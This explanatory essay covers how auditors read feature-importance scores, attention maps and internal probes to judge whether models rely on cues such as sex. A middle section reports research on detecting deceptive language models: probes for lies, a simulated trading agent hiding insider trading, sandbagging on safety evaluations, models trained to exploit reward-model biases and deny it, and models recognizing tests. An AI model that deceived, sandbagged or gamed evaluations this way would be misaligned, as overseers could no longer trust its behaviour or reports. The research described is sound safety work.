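An auditor who receives a chart labelled "feature importance" needs to know which score it shows, because popular tree libraries have different defaults. In scikit-learn, a fitted forest stores MDI under the name `feature_importances_`, rescaled to sum to one. The *Ensembles* chapter of scikit-learn's user guide warns that these scores come from the training data, so they may not show which features matter for predictions on new data, and that they favour features with many distinct values. The guide recommends permutation importance as an alternative without these flaws.

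The warning is about prediction, but an auditor wants to know what the model relies on. The guide introduces the score as an estimate of a feature's "predictive power", then describes a higher value as a larger contribution "to the prediction function", which a reader could easily take to mean greater reliance. However, a feature's MDI can fall while its effect on the output grows, as the fever and cough example showed.

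The release notes for scikit-learn's *Version 1.9* (2026) list no change to the importance scores of forests, but they report a correction to gradient-boosted models, which had computed impurity with the wrong scaling and sometimes produced unexpected trees. If a bank retrains such a model after the update, the trees and the importance chart may change even with identical data and settings. An auditor should therefore record the software version along with the chart.

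R's randomForest package also uses MDI by default, according to HWR Berlin. The post's forests use the option `importance=TRUE`, which adds permutation importance to the output.

Libraries for gradient boosting often count splits instead. The widely used LightGBM returns the number of times the model uses each feature, unless the user asks for "gain", the total improvement from that feature's splits. The description of this setting includes no warning about either score. In an older edition of XGBoost's *Python API Reference*, the function `get_score` also counts splits by default, under the name "weight". But XGBoost's other interface, modelled on scikit-learn, defaults to gain, according to *Xgboost Feature Importance Computed in 3 Ways with Python*, a tutorial from the software company MLJAR. Two analysts using default settings can therefore get different rankings from the same XGBoost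 model.

A separate explanation package can also change which importance measure is shown by default. For LightGBM models, ELI5 shows gain, while LightGBM shows split counts. The two packages even describe gain differently, ELI5 as the average improvement per split and LightGBM as the total.

Suppose a bank trains a LightGBM model with the default settings, which allow 100 trees of up to 31 leaves each. If every tree reaches that limit, each has 30 splits and the model has 3,000. Suppose every tree tests sex exactly once, at the top, and all other splits use income or age. The scores might be as follows.

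| Feature | Number of splits | Average gain per split | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1,900 | 4 | 7,600 |
| Age | 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 |
| Sex | 100 | 30 | 3,000 |

Sex ranks last by number of splits, second by total gain and first by average gain. In the default chart, it accounts for only 3% of the total, although every application passes through a split on sex in all 100 trees. Split counts understate the importance of yes/no features, as MDI does, while average gain can overstate the importance of features used in few splits. A field used in a single split with a gain of 40 would rank above all three features, even if that split affected few applicants.

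A feature's absence from a list of importance scores can be more informative than a low score. One XGBoost function lists only the features that the model uses in at least one split. If sex is an input but is not listed, the model does not rely on it directly, although it may still use a proxy. If sex is listed with a tiny score, at least one split uses it.

### The rank of sex as evidence of discrimination

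Software documentation describes what a command returns, but not how often auditors rely on the result. Published fairness studies show how some researchers interpret importance rankings.

Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson (2023), in *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes*, compared 14 classifiers on four data sets. Two contained Californian census records, from which the classifiers predicted employment and public health coverage. The others concerned law school admissions and the readmission of diabetes patients. Two of the classifiers were an ordinary logistic regression and an ordinary random forest, and the other 12 used various methods to treat men and women more equally. The researchers measured unfairness as

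$$\text{EOD} = \frac{(FPR_{\text{women}} - FPR_{\text{men}}) + (TPR_{\text{women}} - TPR_{\text{men}})}{2}$$

where $FPR$ is the share of true negatives that the classifier wrongly labels positive, and $TPR$ is the share of true positives that it labels correctly. A value of zero counts as equal odds, but it can also hide two opposite differences. If women's false positive rate is ten percentage points higher than men's and their true positive rate is ten points lower, the measure is zero even though the classifier makes more errors of both kinds for women.

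To explain the results, Ghosh and colleagues ranked the features by KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by running the model on altered inputs. Four classifiers with consistently poor accuracy or fairness gave sex more weight than other features, and they suggest that this "may point to the root cause" of the classifiers' problems. KernelSHAP is not a built-in score, but the same reasoning could apply to one.

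That inference is plausible for one of the four, the Reject Option Classifier, which deliberately swaps favourable and unfavourable outcomes between the sexes in borderline cases. It is weaker for the other three, whose problem was poor accuracy. Ranks are relative, so sex can also rise in rank because a badly trained classifier makes little use of anything else. In two of the three, accuracy varied widely between runs, and Murdoch and colleagues advise against interpreting models that change greatly under small changes to the data or the model. One of these two, Learned Fair Representation, has access to sex only during training, according to the paper. A model that doesn't receive sex when it makes predictions can't respond to a change in it, so either this description or the high score must be wrong.

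Low ranks are also poor evidence of fair outcomes. KernelSHAP correctly ranked sex last for two classifiers that never received it as an input. Both still failed to achieve equal odds on the employment data, and their fairness on the health coverage data varied between runs. They were fair on the other two data sets, but the ordinary logistic regression and random forest, which did receive sex, also came close to equal odds there.

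One of the classifiers that didn't use sex as a feature performed so well that the researchers looked for proxies. They fitted linear regressions between sex and the other features and found no obvious candidate. A linear test could miss features that reveal a person's sex only in combination.

The study's best evidence that the importance rank of sex reflects a model's reliance on it is an experiment with altered records. Ghosh and colleagues flipped each person's recorded sex with a probability between 10% and 90%, retrained the classifiers and measured fairness using the true records. For the ordinary logistic regression and random forest, the flips changed the fairness measure on three data sets but not on the law school data, where both models gave sex relatively little weight. A third classifier, which adjusts its outputs to equalize error rates, followed the same pattern. If a model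 makes little use of sex, flipping the records should have little effect. But sex ranked low in only one data set, and the fairness measure averages over whole groups, so it could miss effects on individuals.

Raff, Sylvester and Mills (2018), in *Fair Forests*, used MDI itself to compare ordinary forests with forests designed to be fair. Their training method changes the rule for choosing splits to

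$$G_{\text{fair}} = G_{\text{label}} - G_{\text{protected}}$$

The first term measures how well a split sorts people by the label, and the second measures how well it sorts them by the protected attribute. Suppose one split scores 0.10 on the label and 0.08 on sex, and another scores 0.05 and 0.01. An ordinary tree would choose the first split because it has the higher label score. The fair tree subtracts the second score from the first, so it chooses the second split, which has a difference of 0.04 rather than 0.02.

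On census data for 45,222 adults, the forests predicted who earned at least $50,000 a year. In the ordinary forest, the average prediction for men and women differed by 0.304. In the fair forest, the difference was zero, and accuracy fell from 85.0% to 75.3%. Yet "relationship", an obvious proxy for sex with values such as "husband" and "wife", had the highest MDI in both forests. An auditor who took its high MDI as evidence of discrimination would have flagged the fair forest, even though its average predictions for men and women were identical.

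The fair forest probably got its zero by giving everyone the same label. A second measure, the average difference between a person's prediction and those of the most similar people, was also zero. On a data set of German credit customers, Raff and colleagues trained a separate fair forest to protect each feature in turn, and all of them had exactly the same accuracy, 70%. Different forests would be unlikely to match like this unless they all gave every customer the same label.

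MDI can still rank the features of such a forest. Suppose a tree splits people into two equal groups, in which 20% and 30% earn over $50,000. The split reduces impurity, so the feature it uses gets a positive score. But most people in both groups earn less, so the tree labels everyone "under $50,000". If this is the only split, the feature gets 100% of the importance even though it doesn't affect any label. Switching its value would change the estimated probability of a high income from 20% to 30%, which matters only if someone uses the probability.

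This affects how much one can learn from comparing the two kinds of forest. On the German data, checking account status had the highest MDI in the ordinary forest and housing had the highest in the fair one, and the order of most other features roughly reversed. Raff and colleagues consider such comparisons useful for people who build fair models. They suggest, for instance, that the low scores for capital gains and losses in the fair census forest may be a reason to collect more data on women with investments. They assume that a low score is evidence of a link between investments and sex in the data. If the forest gives everyone the same label, however, its charts show how the new rule chose splits but not which features decide the labels.

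### Attention maps in factory inspection

Attention scores also appear in industrial inspection, where engineers want to check that an image classifier has found a real defect. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, observe that studies in this field usually show that a heatmap highlights the right region but don't test whether the highlighted pixels drive the prediction.

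They ran such a test on networks that sort maps of semiconductor wafers into nine classes by the pattern of faulty chips. For a small vision transformer, they used attention rollout, which averages the attention weights over heads and multiplies the results across layers. For three other networks, they used Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method. They then erased pixels in order of their rank in each heatmap and tracked the network's confidence in its answer. A lower average confidence indicates a better heatmap, because it means the network needed the top-ranked pixels.

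Attention rollout scored 0.211, and Grad-CAM scored between 0.432 and 0.525 on the other networks. The difference could have come from the networks, so Jia and colleagues also applied one method, RISE, to all four. RISE masks random parts of an image many times and records how the output changes. It scored about 0.1 on every network, which suggests that the explanation methods caused most of the earlier gap. Attention rollout therefore did better than Grad-CAM but worse than RISE, which doesn't use the network's internal weights.

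The ranking of the networks also depended on how the researchers erased pixels. In the main test they set pixels to zero, and when they blurred them instead, the ranking reversed. Each pixel of a wafer map stands for background, a working chip or a faulty one, so blurring creates values between these categories that no real map contains. Setting pixels to zero avoids such values but can make part of the wafer look like background. Jia and colleagues therefore recommend that companies publish a heatmap only with a measured score, the result of a method such as RISE for comparison, and a description of how they erased the pixels.

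## Internal signals used to check language models for deception

Impurity importance and attention weights score a model's inputs. Deception is not an input, so developers who want to know whether a language model is lying or hiding a goal look for signs of it in the model's activations, the vectors of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. Linear probes and sparse autoencoders are two ways to read activations with little compute.

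### Probes and sparse-autoencoder features

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations from labelled examples. For an activation vector $h$, it outputs the probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where training sets the direction $w$ and the number $b$. To look for applicants' sex in a model that reads loan letters, an auditor would collect letters from men and women, record the model's vector at the end of each letter, and train a probe to tell the two groups apart. Each later reading takes almost no computation.

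A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It learns a long list of directions $d_i$ such that a few of them, added together, nearly reproduce any activation vector:

$$h \approx c + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $c$ is a constant vector, and most of the strengths $f_i$ are zero for any one token. Researchers call each direction a feature and name it after the texts in which it is active. The name is a guess, so a feature called "deception" may respond to stories about liars but not to the model's own lies.

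An attention weight shows how much one head took from one position, while a probe shows what information a vector contains, wherever in the text it came from. If a loan applicant never states her sex but mentions a women's college, the word "college" might have a tiny weight in every head even though a probe detects that she is a woman. A probe can reveal that a model has inferred a prohibited attribute from a proxy, but it can't show whether the loan decision depends on that attribute.

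### Information that a model has but does not use

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the task, every main verb was in the past tense, so learning to distinguish tenses could not improve the networks' answers. Probes could still predict the tense of new sentences from the networks' vectors. For one recurrent network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% for the same network trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing.

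Much of this information came from the ready-made word vectors the networks started with. When they started from random vectors instead, the two figures fell to about 63% and 64%. In another test with artificial strings, a probe could detect whether a string contained the letter "c", even though the researchers had inserted the letter at random and the task did not involve it.

An auditor who treated a successful probe for sex as proof that the model relies on it could therefore raise a false alarm. Ravichander and colleagues note that a negative result can be more informative than a positive one, since a model cannot use information it does not have. But a failed linear probe shows only that the information is not available in a simple form at the layer probed.

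In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a property by removing it from the model's final vectors. They trained a linear classifier to read the property from those vectors, then erased the directions it used. If the classifier reads only the first of two numbers, for example, the vector (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). They repeated this until no new classifier did better than always guessing the most common label, then measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they erased the same number of random directions.

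Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly. In this test it could see the word it had to predict.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the most common label | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
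| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place etc.) | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes detected phrase boundaries accurately, but erasing that information did not hurt the model's performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with how much removing a property hurt performance (rank correlation of 0.085).

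The random control matters most for grammatical relations. Erasing them meant removing 738 of the vector's 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random ones was nearly as destructive, so most of the damage is weak evidence that the model relies on grammar. Erasing a property can also remove related information. When Elazar and colleagues gave the grammatical labels back to the model and retrained its last step, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%.

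A finding that a model does not use a property may hold only under the conditions of the test. When BERT predicted hidden words, as it was trained to do, erasing information about phrase starts and ends lowered its accuracy by 0.6 and 1.1 percentage points more than erasing random directions, so the boundaries were slightly useful. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that BERT may use them in earlier layers, which erasing them at the last layer would not detect.

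### How well deception probes work

Several later studies use a probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) as their baseline. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes its training. The model is instructed to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, and the same factual statement follows either instruction. The probe learns to tell from the activations which instruction the model received. It ignores the last five tokens, so its input from a sentence about blue whales might end at "The blue whale is the". This prevents it from learning whether the finished statement is true, and is meant to make it detect the intention to deceive.

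The probe seemed to work well beyond its training data. The test sets included a simulated trading agent that hides its use of an insider tip from its boss, and a model that deliberately does badly on safety evaluations (sandbagging). On these, the probe distinguished deceptive responses from honest ones with an AUC above 0.96, where guessing gives 0.5. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary ones.

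Cooney, Africa and Irving (*Did you lie?*, 2026) could reproduce that detection rate only by copying an apparent error in the published code. The probe scores a response by averaging the scores of its tokens, but the code set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across all responses. When the threshold was set from whole-response scores, detection on the role-play data fell from 96% to 73.2%. The original threshold must have been too low, flagging more than 1% of ordinary responses.

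A probe that catches 73.2% of deceptive responses and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones would still produce mostly false alarms if deception is rare. Among 100,000 responses of which 100 are deceptive, it would catch about 73 and wrongly flag about 1,000.

The probe also flags some honest answers, fiction and harmless role-play. When Natarajan and colleagues trained it on Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model from Google, its average AUC across ten data sets was 0.689. On one set, where prompts push the model to contradict facts it otherwise gets right, the AUC was 0.374, so honest answers tended to score as more deceptive than lies.

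The wording of the two instructions explained 70.6% of the variation among 2,000 probes. A pair of instructions about lying under pressure raised the score from 0.374 to 0.697, although the researchers picked this pair after seeing the results. Probes trained and tested on the same data set scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. The activations therefore contained information that separated honest from deceptive answers, but the general probe used a different direction.

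von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, investigated what such probes read instead. They had models answer factual questions both as a normal assistant and as a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. At first, each answer followed the instruction that had produced it, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the instruction. The researchers then placed both the true and the false answer after the flat-earther's instruction.

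In another test, the correct answer broke a formatting rule and the wrong answer obeyed it. For example, when the prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model's answer was either "(13)" or "[11]". The table shows the AUC for separating true from false answers in Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training data of the probe | Different instructions | Same instruction | Correct answer breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
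| Honest or dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Simple facts, including cases where the instruction demands a false answer | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Most of the probes had learned to detect disobedience because lying and disobeying had gone together in their training data. A probe can thus depend on a shortcut, like the models it checks. The probe in the last row, which von Klinski and colleagues designed, did much better because its training data separated lying from disobedience. Its perfect score on the formatting test is unsurprising because they built the data to remove that problem. They expect other shortcuts to remain.

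It is debatable whether a model speaking as a flat-earther is lying. Von Klinski and colleagues count any statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says when acting as a normal assistant, because a user reads the same falsehood either way.

### Why examples of deception are hard to find

Researchers who plant a cue and randomize the labels know that an accurate model must use the cue, but nobody has a comparable method for creating a known case of deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that this lack of reliable examples is the main obstacle to progress. They focus on strategic deception, in which a model tries to make someone believe something false to achieve a goal. Labelling a response as strategically deceptive therefore requires knowing the model's beliefs and goals.

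Some apparent deception may be only a learned response. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may have learned that whining opens doors, without any idea of what its owner believes. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice probably isn't trying to mislead her. To tell the difference, researchers have to vary the situation and see whether the behaviour adapts to what the other party knows.

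A second difficulty is that role-play can look like deception. One popular test casts the model as a secret service agent who must answer the president's question about a security breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a lie, but surrounded it with descriptions of the agent's posture and voice, as in a novel. When Smith and colleagues asked the model who would write prompts of this kind, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The model may have been writing a character's lines rather than trying to deceive the user.

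A prompt can also change what a model believes. When told that it was Qwen, a different company's model, Gemini usually maintained this identity even under questioning, but it dropped the roles from the secret-agent tests almost as soon as it was told to stop role-playing. Smith and colleagues conclude that Gemini may have sincerely believed it was Qwen, in which case a detector would be right not to flag deception.

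They consider several ways around these problems and find each incomplete. Researchers could try to detect statements the model knows are false instead of deceptive intent, but they would still need to know what the model believes. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a plan to deceive stated there is good evidence of deception. However, labels based on such plans count all unstated deception as honest. Researchers could also train a belief into a model, but they would then have to check that the model really holds it.

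Cooney and colleagues add that this check is itself a kind of lie detection, so researchers can test detectors only on lies that someone has already detected in another way. They tried to meet the requirement by training 13 models to lie about something their written reasoning showed they knew. One type of model used feminine endings when it translated a female user's sentences into French, but denied knowing her sex when she asked.

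On these models, the Goldowsky-Dill probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on lies and honest answers) was 0.52, barely better than guessing. It had been 0.85 on lies that came from instructions. The AUC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so some signal remained, but a threshold set on ordinary conversations no longer separated lies from honest answers. A probe that reads the model's reply to "Did you lie?" did somewhat better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.65.

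A second language model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

Even with perfect labels, a probe can work on new kinds of lies only if they share something inside the model with the lies it was trained on. To show how this shared feature could be missing, Smith and colleagues describe a chess program that often plays a certain kind of attack. An opponent can see the pattern, but the program may find each move by a separate search and have no component that represents the attack. They claim only that nobody can currently test whether a detector works on strategic deception, not that detectors must fail in this way.

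### Searching for a hidden objective

In an auditing game, investigators try to find a behaviour that someone has deliberately trained into a model, which avoids part of this problem. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit the biases of the system that scores a model's answers during training, and to deny having this goal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams who did not know the objective found it. This result does not show how much internal features contributed, because a team can combine them with ordinary questioning and other methods.

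Sheshadri and colleagues compared the tools one at a time. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations, and had an AI agent investigate each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which used a second model to write many text openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. SAE features provided little benefit overall. Steering the model toward honesty by adding a direction to its activations lowered success to 22.3%, partly because the steered models produced false confessions of faults, which misled the agent.

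SAE features did help in one case. Through conversation alone, the agent found a model's bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs. Features related to AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about specific policies, and it then found the bias in 8 runs. With each of three other tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15. In another case, the features were related to programming competitions, which was close to the hidden behaviour of faking solutions to impossible coding problems, but the agent asked general coding questions and missed it.

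In the successful case, the features provided a lead and the model's answers provided the evidence. Even that success may be harder to achieve in a real audit. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results from such games depend on how the researchers implanted the behaviour and may not carry over to behaviour that arises naturally.

### Checking whether a model recognizes a test

Developers have begun to use internal signals to check their own models before release. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a 2025 report on the model's safety evaluations, was the company's first to include tools that examine a model's internal workings. One concern was that the model might behave well only because it recognized that it was being tested. According to *tim hua's shortform*, the model became more aware of evaluations later in training, and SAE features related to evaluations,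 including one labelled "AI safety", activated more often.

Besides observing this correlation, Anthropic's researchers changed the model's activations along these feature directions while it ran, which tests whether the model uses what the features represent.

Anthropic continued this work in 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6, using SAE features, activation oracles (models trained to describe activations in words) and attribution graphs (which trace how internal features affect one another). It published the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview in April. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* explains that the company searched the activations for signs that the model recognized a test without mentioning it, then suppressed those signals to see whether its behaviour changed. *Section 4b*, a set of outside notes on the system card, describes an automated system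 that sampled transcripts during training and used features for deception, cheating on tasks and awareness of evaluations.

If a model behaves worse when researchers suppress its "this is a test" features, its good behaviour probably depended partly on detecting the test. To rule out general damage, they also need to suppress random directions of the same size, as Elazar and colleagues did. If suppressing the test features changes nothing, the model may not use them, or it may represent the test in other directions that the SAE missed.

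### Where the comparison with impurity and attention fails

Internal signals share the main weakness of impurity and attention scores because they can be obtained without changing the model or its input. They are also weaker evidence in one respect, because a probe is not part of the model and can be highly accurate at detecting information that never affects the output. By contrast, a positive impurity score proves that at least one split in the forest tests the feature, and an attention weight is a number that the network multiplies by.

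A probe is also trained on its own data and can fail when the audited cases differ from that data. Impurity and raw attention scores don't have this problem, but attention scores calibrated against ablations do.

Probes have an advantage over attention weights when the result is negative. A low attention weight leaves open that the information reached the output by another route. But if several kinds of probe fail to find an applicant's sex at any layer or position, the model has much less information about it to use.

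The largest difference is how an auditor can check the signal. If a probe finds that a loan model has inferred an applicant's sex from a letter, the auditor can rewrite the words that reveal it and see whether the decision changes. A lie has no such words to replace, so researchers have to alter the activations instead, and the result depends on whether they have found the right direction.

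## Whether a low score can show that a cue is not used

An auditor who goes from "the bar for sex is short" to "the model does not use sex" relies on several premises that usually go unstated:

- The score tracks reliance, so features with a larger effect on the output get higher scores.
- A threshold separates the features that the model uses from those it does not, and sex falls below it.
- No other feature carries information about sex into the model.
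- The cases behind the score resemble the people whom the model will judge.
- Nobody has shaped the score.

An auditor who claims only that the model ignores the sex field itself can drop the premise about other features but still needs the remaining premises.

Whether a score tracks a model's reliance on a cue varies from model to model. The impurity importance of a cough fell when a model came to depend on it more, and a text classifier gave only 8.6% of its attention to the articles that decided nearly every prediction. Corrected impurity measures remove much of the bias against yes/no features, but they still rank features by how well they predict the label. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which compares ways of scoring the features behind single predictions, finds no method that is best in all conditions and advises choosing one by its measured accuracy instead of its reputation. An auditor can therefore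 assume that a score tracks reliance only after testing that score on the kind of model being audited.

Even a perfect ranking would not show how low a score must be before a feature counts as unused, because the feature in last place may still affect the output. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, describe a model that adds two features with equal weights, where one feature tends to be high when the other is low. If the scores have to add up to the variance of the output, both features score close to zero. Suppose their correlation is −0.95 and the model also adds a third, independent feature with the same weight. If each feature has a variance of 1, the first two together contribute only 0.1 to the variance of the output and the third contributes 1. The third therefore gets 91% of the importance and the other two get 4.5% each, although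 a one-unit change in any of them changes the output by the same amount. The only natural threshold is when the model does not include the feature at all, as when no split in a forest tests it.

Whether test cases resemble real applicants matters because the same model can produce different importance rankings in different populations. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2023), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, illustrate this with the risk of catching measles, which they put at 90% for people who are exposed without immunity, 3% for people who are exposed but immune, and zero for everyone else. Where almost nobody is exposed or immune, exposure matters most, because becoming exposed raises the risk from 0 to 90% while becoming immune leaves it at 0. Where almost everyone is both, immunity matters most, because losing it raises the risk from 3% to 90% while avoiding exposure lowers it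 only from 3% to 0.

*Model-Agnostic Auditing* (Hansen and Loftus, 2023) simulates hiring in which 63% of job seekers of one gender apply but only 23% of the other, so a data set of applicants misrepresents the people looking for work. The chance of an interview rises with age for one gender and falls with age for the other. In a chart that averages over everyone, these opposite age effects partly cancel, and an auditor could conclude that age hardly matters.

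A developer can make a cue's importance score low while the model still uses the cue, so a low score that the audited company computed is weaker evidence than one the auditor computed.

### Direct tests and how they fail

Changing the attribute alone is a test that matches the definition of reliance. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) applies a version of this test to software that scores job applicants. The audit neutralizes listed features that could reveal a protected attribute, runs the model again and flags each decision that changes. This takes two runs per decision, or 20,000 runs for 10,000 applicants. The audit misses any proxy that is not on the list.

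Switching one field can also create a person who could not exist. Mase and colleagues give as examples people who finished high school before they were born and patients whose systolic blood pressure is below their diastolic. A loan application that lists maternity leave becomes similarly odd when the auditor changes the applicant's sex to male. If the prediction changes, the model relies on sex in the strict sense, but perhaps only for applications that the bank will never receive. An auditor who wants to show that real applicants are affected should look for pairs where both versions are plausible.

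The auditor should compare predicted probabilities as well as decisions. If the bank requires a predicted repayment probability of 0.7, an applicant whose probability drops from 0.40 to 0.35 when the sex field changes is refused either way, so comparing only decisions would miss the change.

A changed decision shows that the model relies on sex, but not that sex was the main reason for the refusal. Mase and colleagues compare this to an election that a candidate loses by 10,000 votes. An issue that lost her 11,000 votes seems to explain the defeat, but ten different issues may each have lost her that many.

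Permutation, which shuffles a column's values, creates many impossible cases of the same kind. Hooker and Mentch (2019) point out in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that shuffling pregnancy status in a data set that also includes gender tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. The model has no data on pregnant men, so it has to extrapolate.

One experiment tested how correlation between features affects permutation importance, using ten features whose true weights were chosen in advance. When all the features were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly for linear models, random forests and neural networks. When the first two features had a correlation of 0.9, the ranking stayed correct for the linear models. For the forests and networks, it placed those two features above three others with the same weight, and often above a feature with a weight 20%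 larger.

A smaller experiment shows why. The label depended only on feature 1, which was correlated with feature 2. The forest's predictions followed feature 1 where there were data, but depended on both features in the empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low. Shuffling feature 2 moved many cases into these corners, so feature 2 got a substantial score even though hardly any real case lies there. *TRIP* (2025) offers a statistical test to detect when such extrapolation has inflated a permutation score.

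The usual remedy, conditional permutation, draws the new value from those that are plausible given the other features. For instance, a 60-year-old's years of work experience would come from other people of about that age. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) tries such restrictions on Hooker and Mentch's ten features and finds that they give lower scores than free shuffling.

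Lower scores can mislead an auditor in the opposite direction, by making a feature the model relies on look unimportant. For a linear model, Hooker and Mentch prove that a feature's conditional score is proportional to its squared weight times the variance that remains once the other features are known. If two normally distributed features have a correlation of 0.9, only 19% of each one's variance remains, so its score falls to 19% of what it would be if the features were independent, although the model uses it just as much. If the other fields reveal an applicant's sex with certainty, the new value always equals the old one, so the score is zero even for a model that decides every case by the sex field.

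Hooker and Mentch nevertheless prefer the conditional version because it avoids extrapolation, while Zhu and Apley consider underestimation just as serious. Underestimation is worse when the aim is to clear a model, because it leads auditors to clear models that do use the cue. Zhu and Apley propose adding up the effects of small changes along paths that stay close to the data, and in their tests this avoids both errors. The conditional method also needs a good model of how the features depend on one another, and *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) notes that a good conditional sampler is one way to make the method reliable.

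Ablating one of several redundant words may change nothing, even if the model relies on them, as the experiments on attention showed. Zhou and colleagues add that the order of removal matters, because if either of two inputs is enough to produce a response, whichever the auditor removes first looks useless.

Hooker and Mentch recommend removing features in pairs, because their joint effect can't be calculated from single scores. With 20 features there are 190 pairs, which is manageable. But the test would also fail if a third feature were redundant with the pair, and there are 1,140 groups of three and more than a million groups of all sizes.

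Retraining without the feature avoids impossible inputs but tests a different model from the one the bank uses. Zhou and colleagues point out that if the original model relied only on feature 1 and the new one is just as accurate with feature 2, the unchanged accuracy wrongly suggests that feature 1 did not matter. Retraining does show whether the bank could do without the feature.

An auditor may have only a table of past scores and no way to run the model. For this case, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Distill-and-Compare*, train a transparent model to imitate the scores, then plot each feature's effect in that model. They tested this on a Chicago Police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting. The released data had 16 features, and the police said the score used eight of them. The imitation gave importance to those eight and none to the other eight, which included race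 and sex. A second model, trained to predict actual outcomes, did use the other eight, so their flat plots in the imitation were not due to a lack of signal.

This method works only if the imitation is close. On COMPAS, which scores defendants from 1 to 10, every imitation had a typical error of about 2 points or more, and a statistical test suggested that the public data lacked features the tool uses. A flat line for race in such an imitation would be weak evidence that COMPAS does not use race. Even a perfect imitation could show a flat line for race if the original score used postcodes as a proxy for it, since the imitation could use the postcodes too.

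### Proxies and indirect influence

Deleting the sex field from a model's inputs does not remove the information if other features reveal it. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the examples of a name on a résumé, which can reveal gender on its own, and the items in a browsing history, which can reveal it in combination. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) calls single features like these simple proxies and sets of features complex proxies. It adds that there is no agreed way to measure the link between a feature and a protected attribute. Averages such as correlation are a common suggestion, but a surname that identifies a small ethnic group with certainty may barely affect an average over all applicants.

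Permutation scores for the protected attribute itself cannot reveal a proxy. König, Molnar and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Feature Importance*, prove this for a whole family of measures. For feature $j$ and any chosen set $G$ of other variables, they define

$$\text{RFI}_j^G = \mathbb{E}\left[L(Y, f(\tilde X_j^G, X_R))\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[L(Y, f(X_j, X_R))\right]$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $X_R$ are the model's other inputs, and $\tilde X_j^G$ is a replacement value drawn from those plausible given the variables in $G$. The measure is ordinary permutation importance if $G$ is empty and conditional permutation importance if $G$ contains all the other inputs.

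If the model does not use a feature directly, replacing the feature's value changes neither the predictions nor the loss, so the score is zero whatever $G$ contains. A bank that removes race from its model and then reports zero importance for race has confirmed only that it removed the column.

König and colleagues find a protected attribute's indirect influence by looking at the other features. They measure a feature's importance once with nothing in $G$ and once with the attribute in $G$. If the importance changes, the feature must be statistically related to the attribute. The size of any drop shows how much of the feature's importance could come from this relationship.

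In one simulation, a linear model sums two features and ignores two others. If this were a loan model, the four features could be age, work experience, salary and savings. Age affects experience and savings, experience affects salary, and the model uses only salary and savings. The table shows the scores these effects produce at the strengths used in the simulation.

| Feature | Nothing in G | Age | Experience | Age and experience |
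|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | 4.18 | 2.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Savings | 4.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| Age | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Experience | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Age has an importance of zero in every column, but taking it into account roughly halves the importance of salary and savings. If the auditor accepts experience as a legitimate reason for a decision, experience goes in $G$. Adding age then doesn't change the score for salary, so experience accounts for the whole link between age and salary. Adding age lowers the score for savings from 3 to 2, so part of the link between age and savings remains unexplained.

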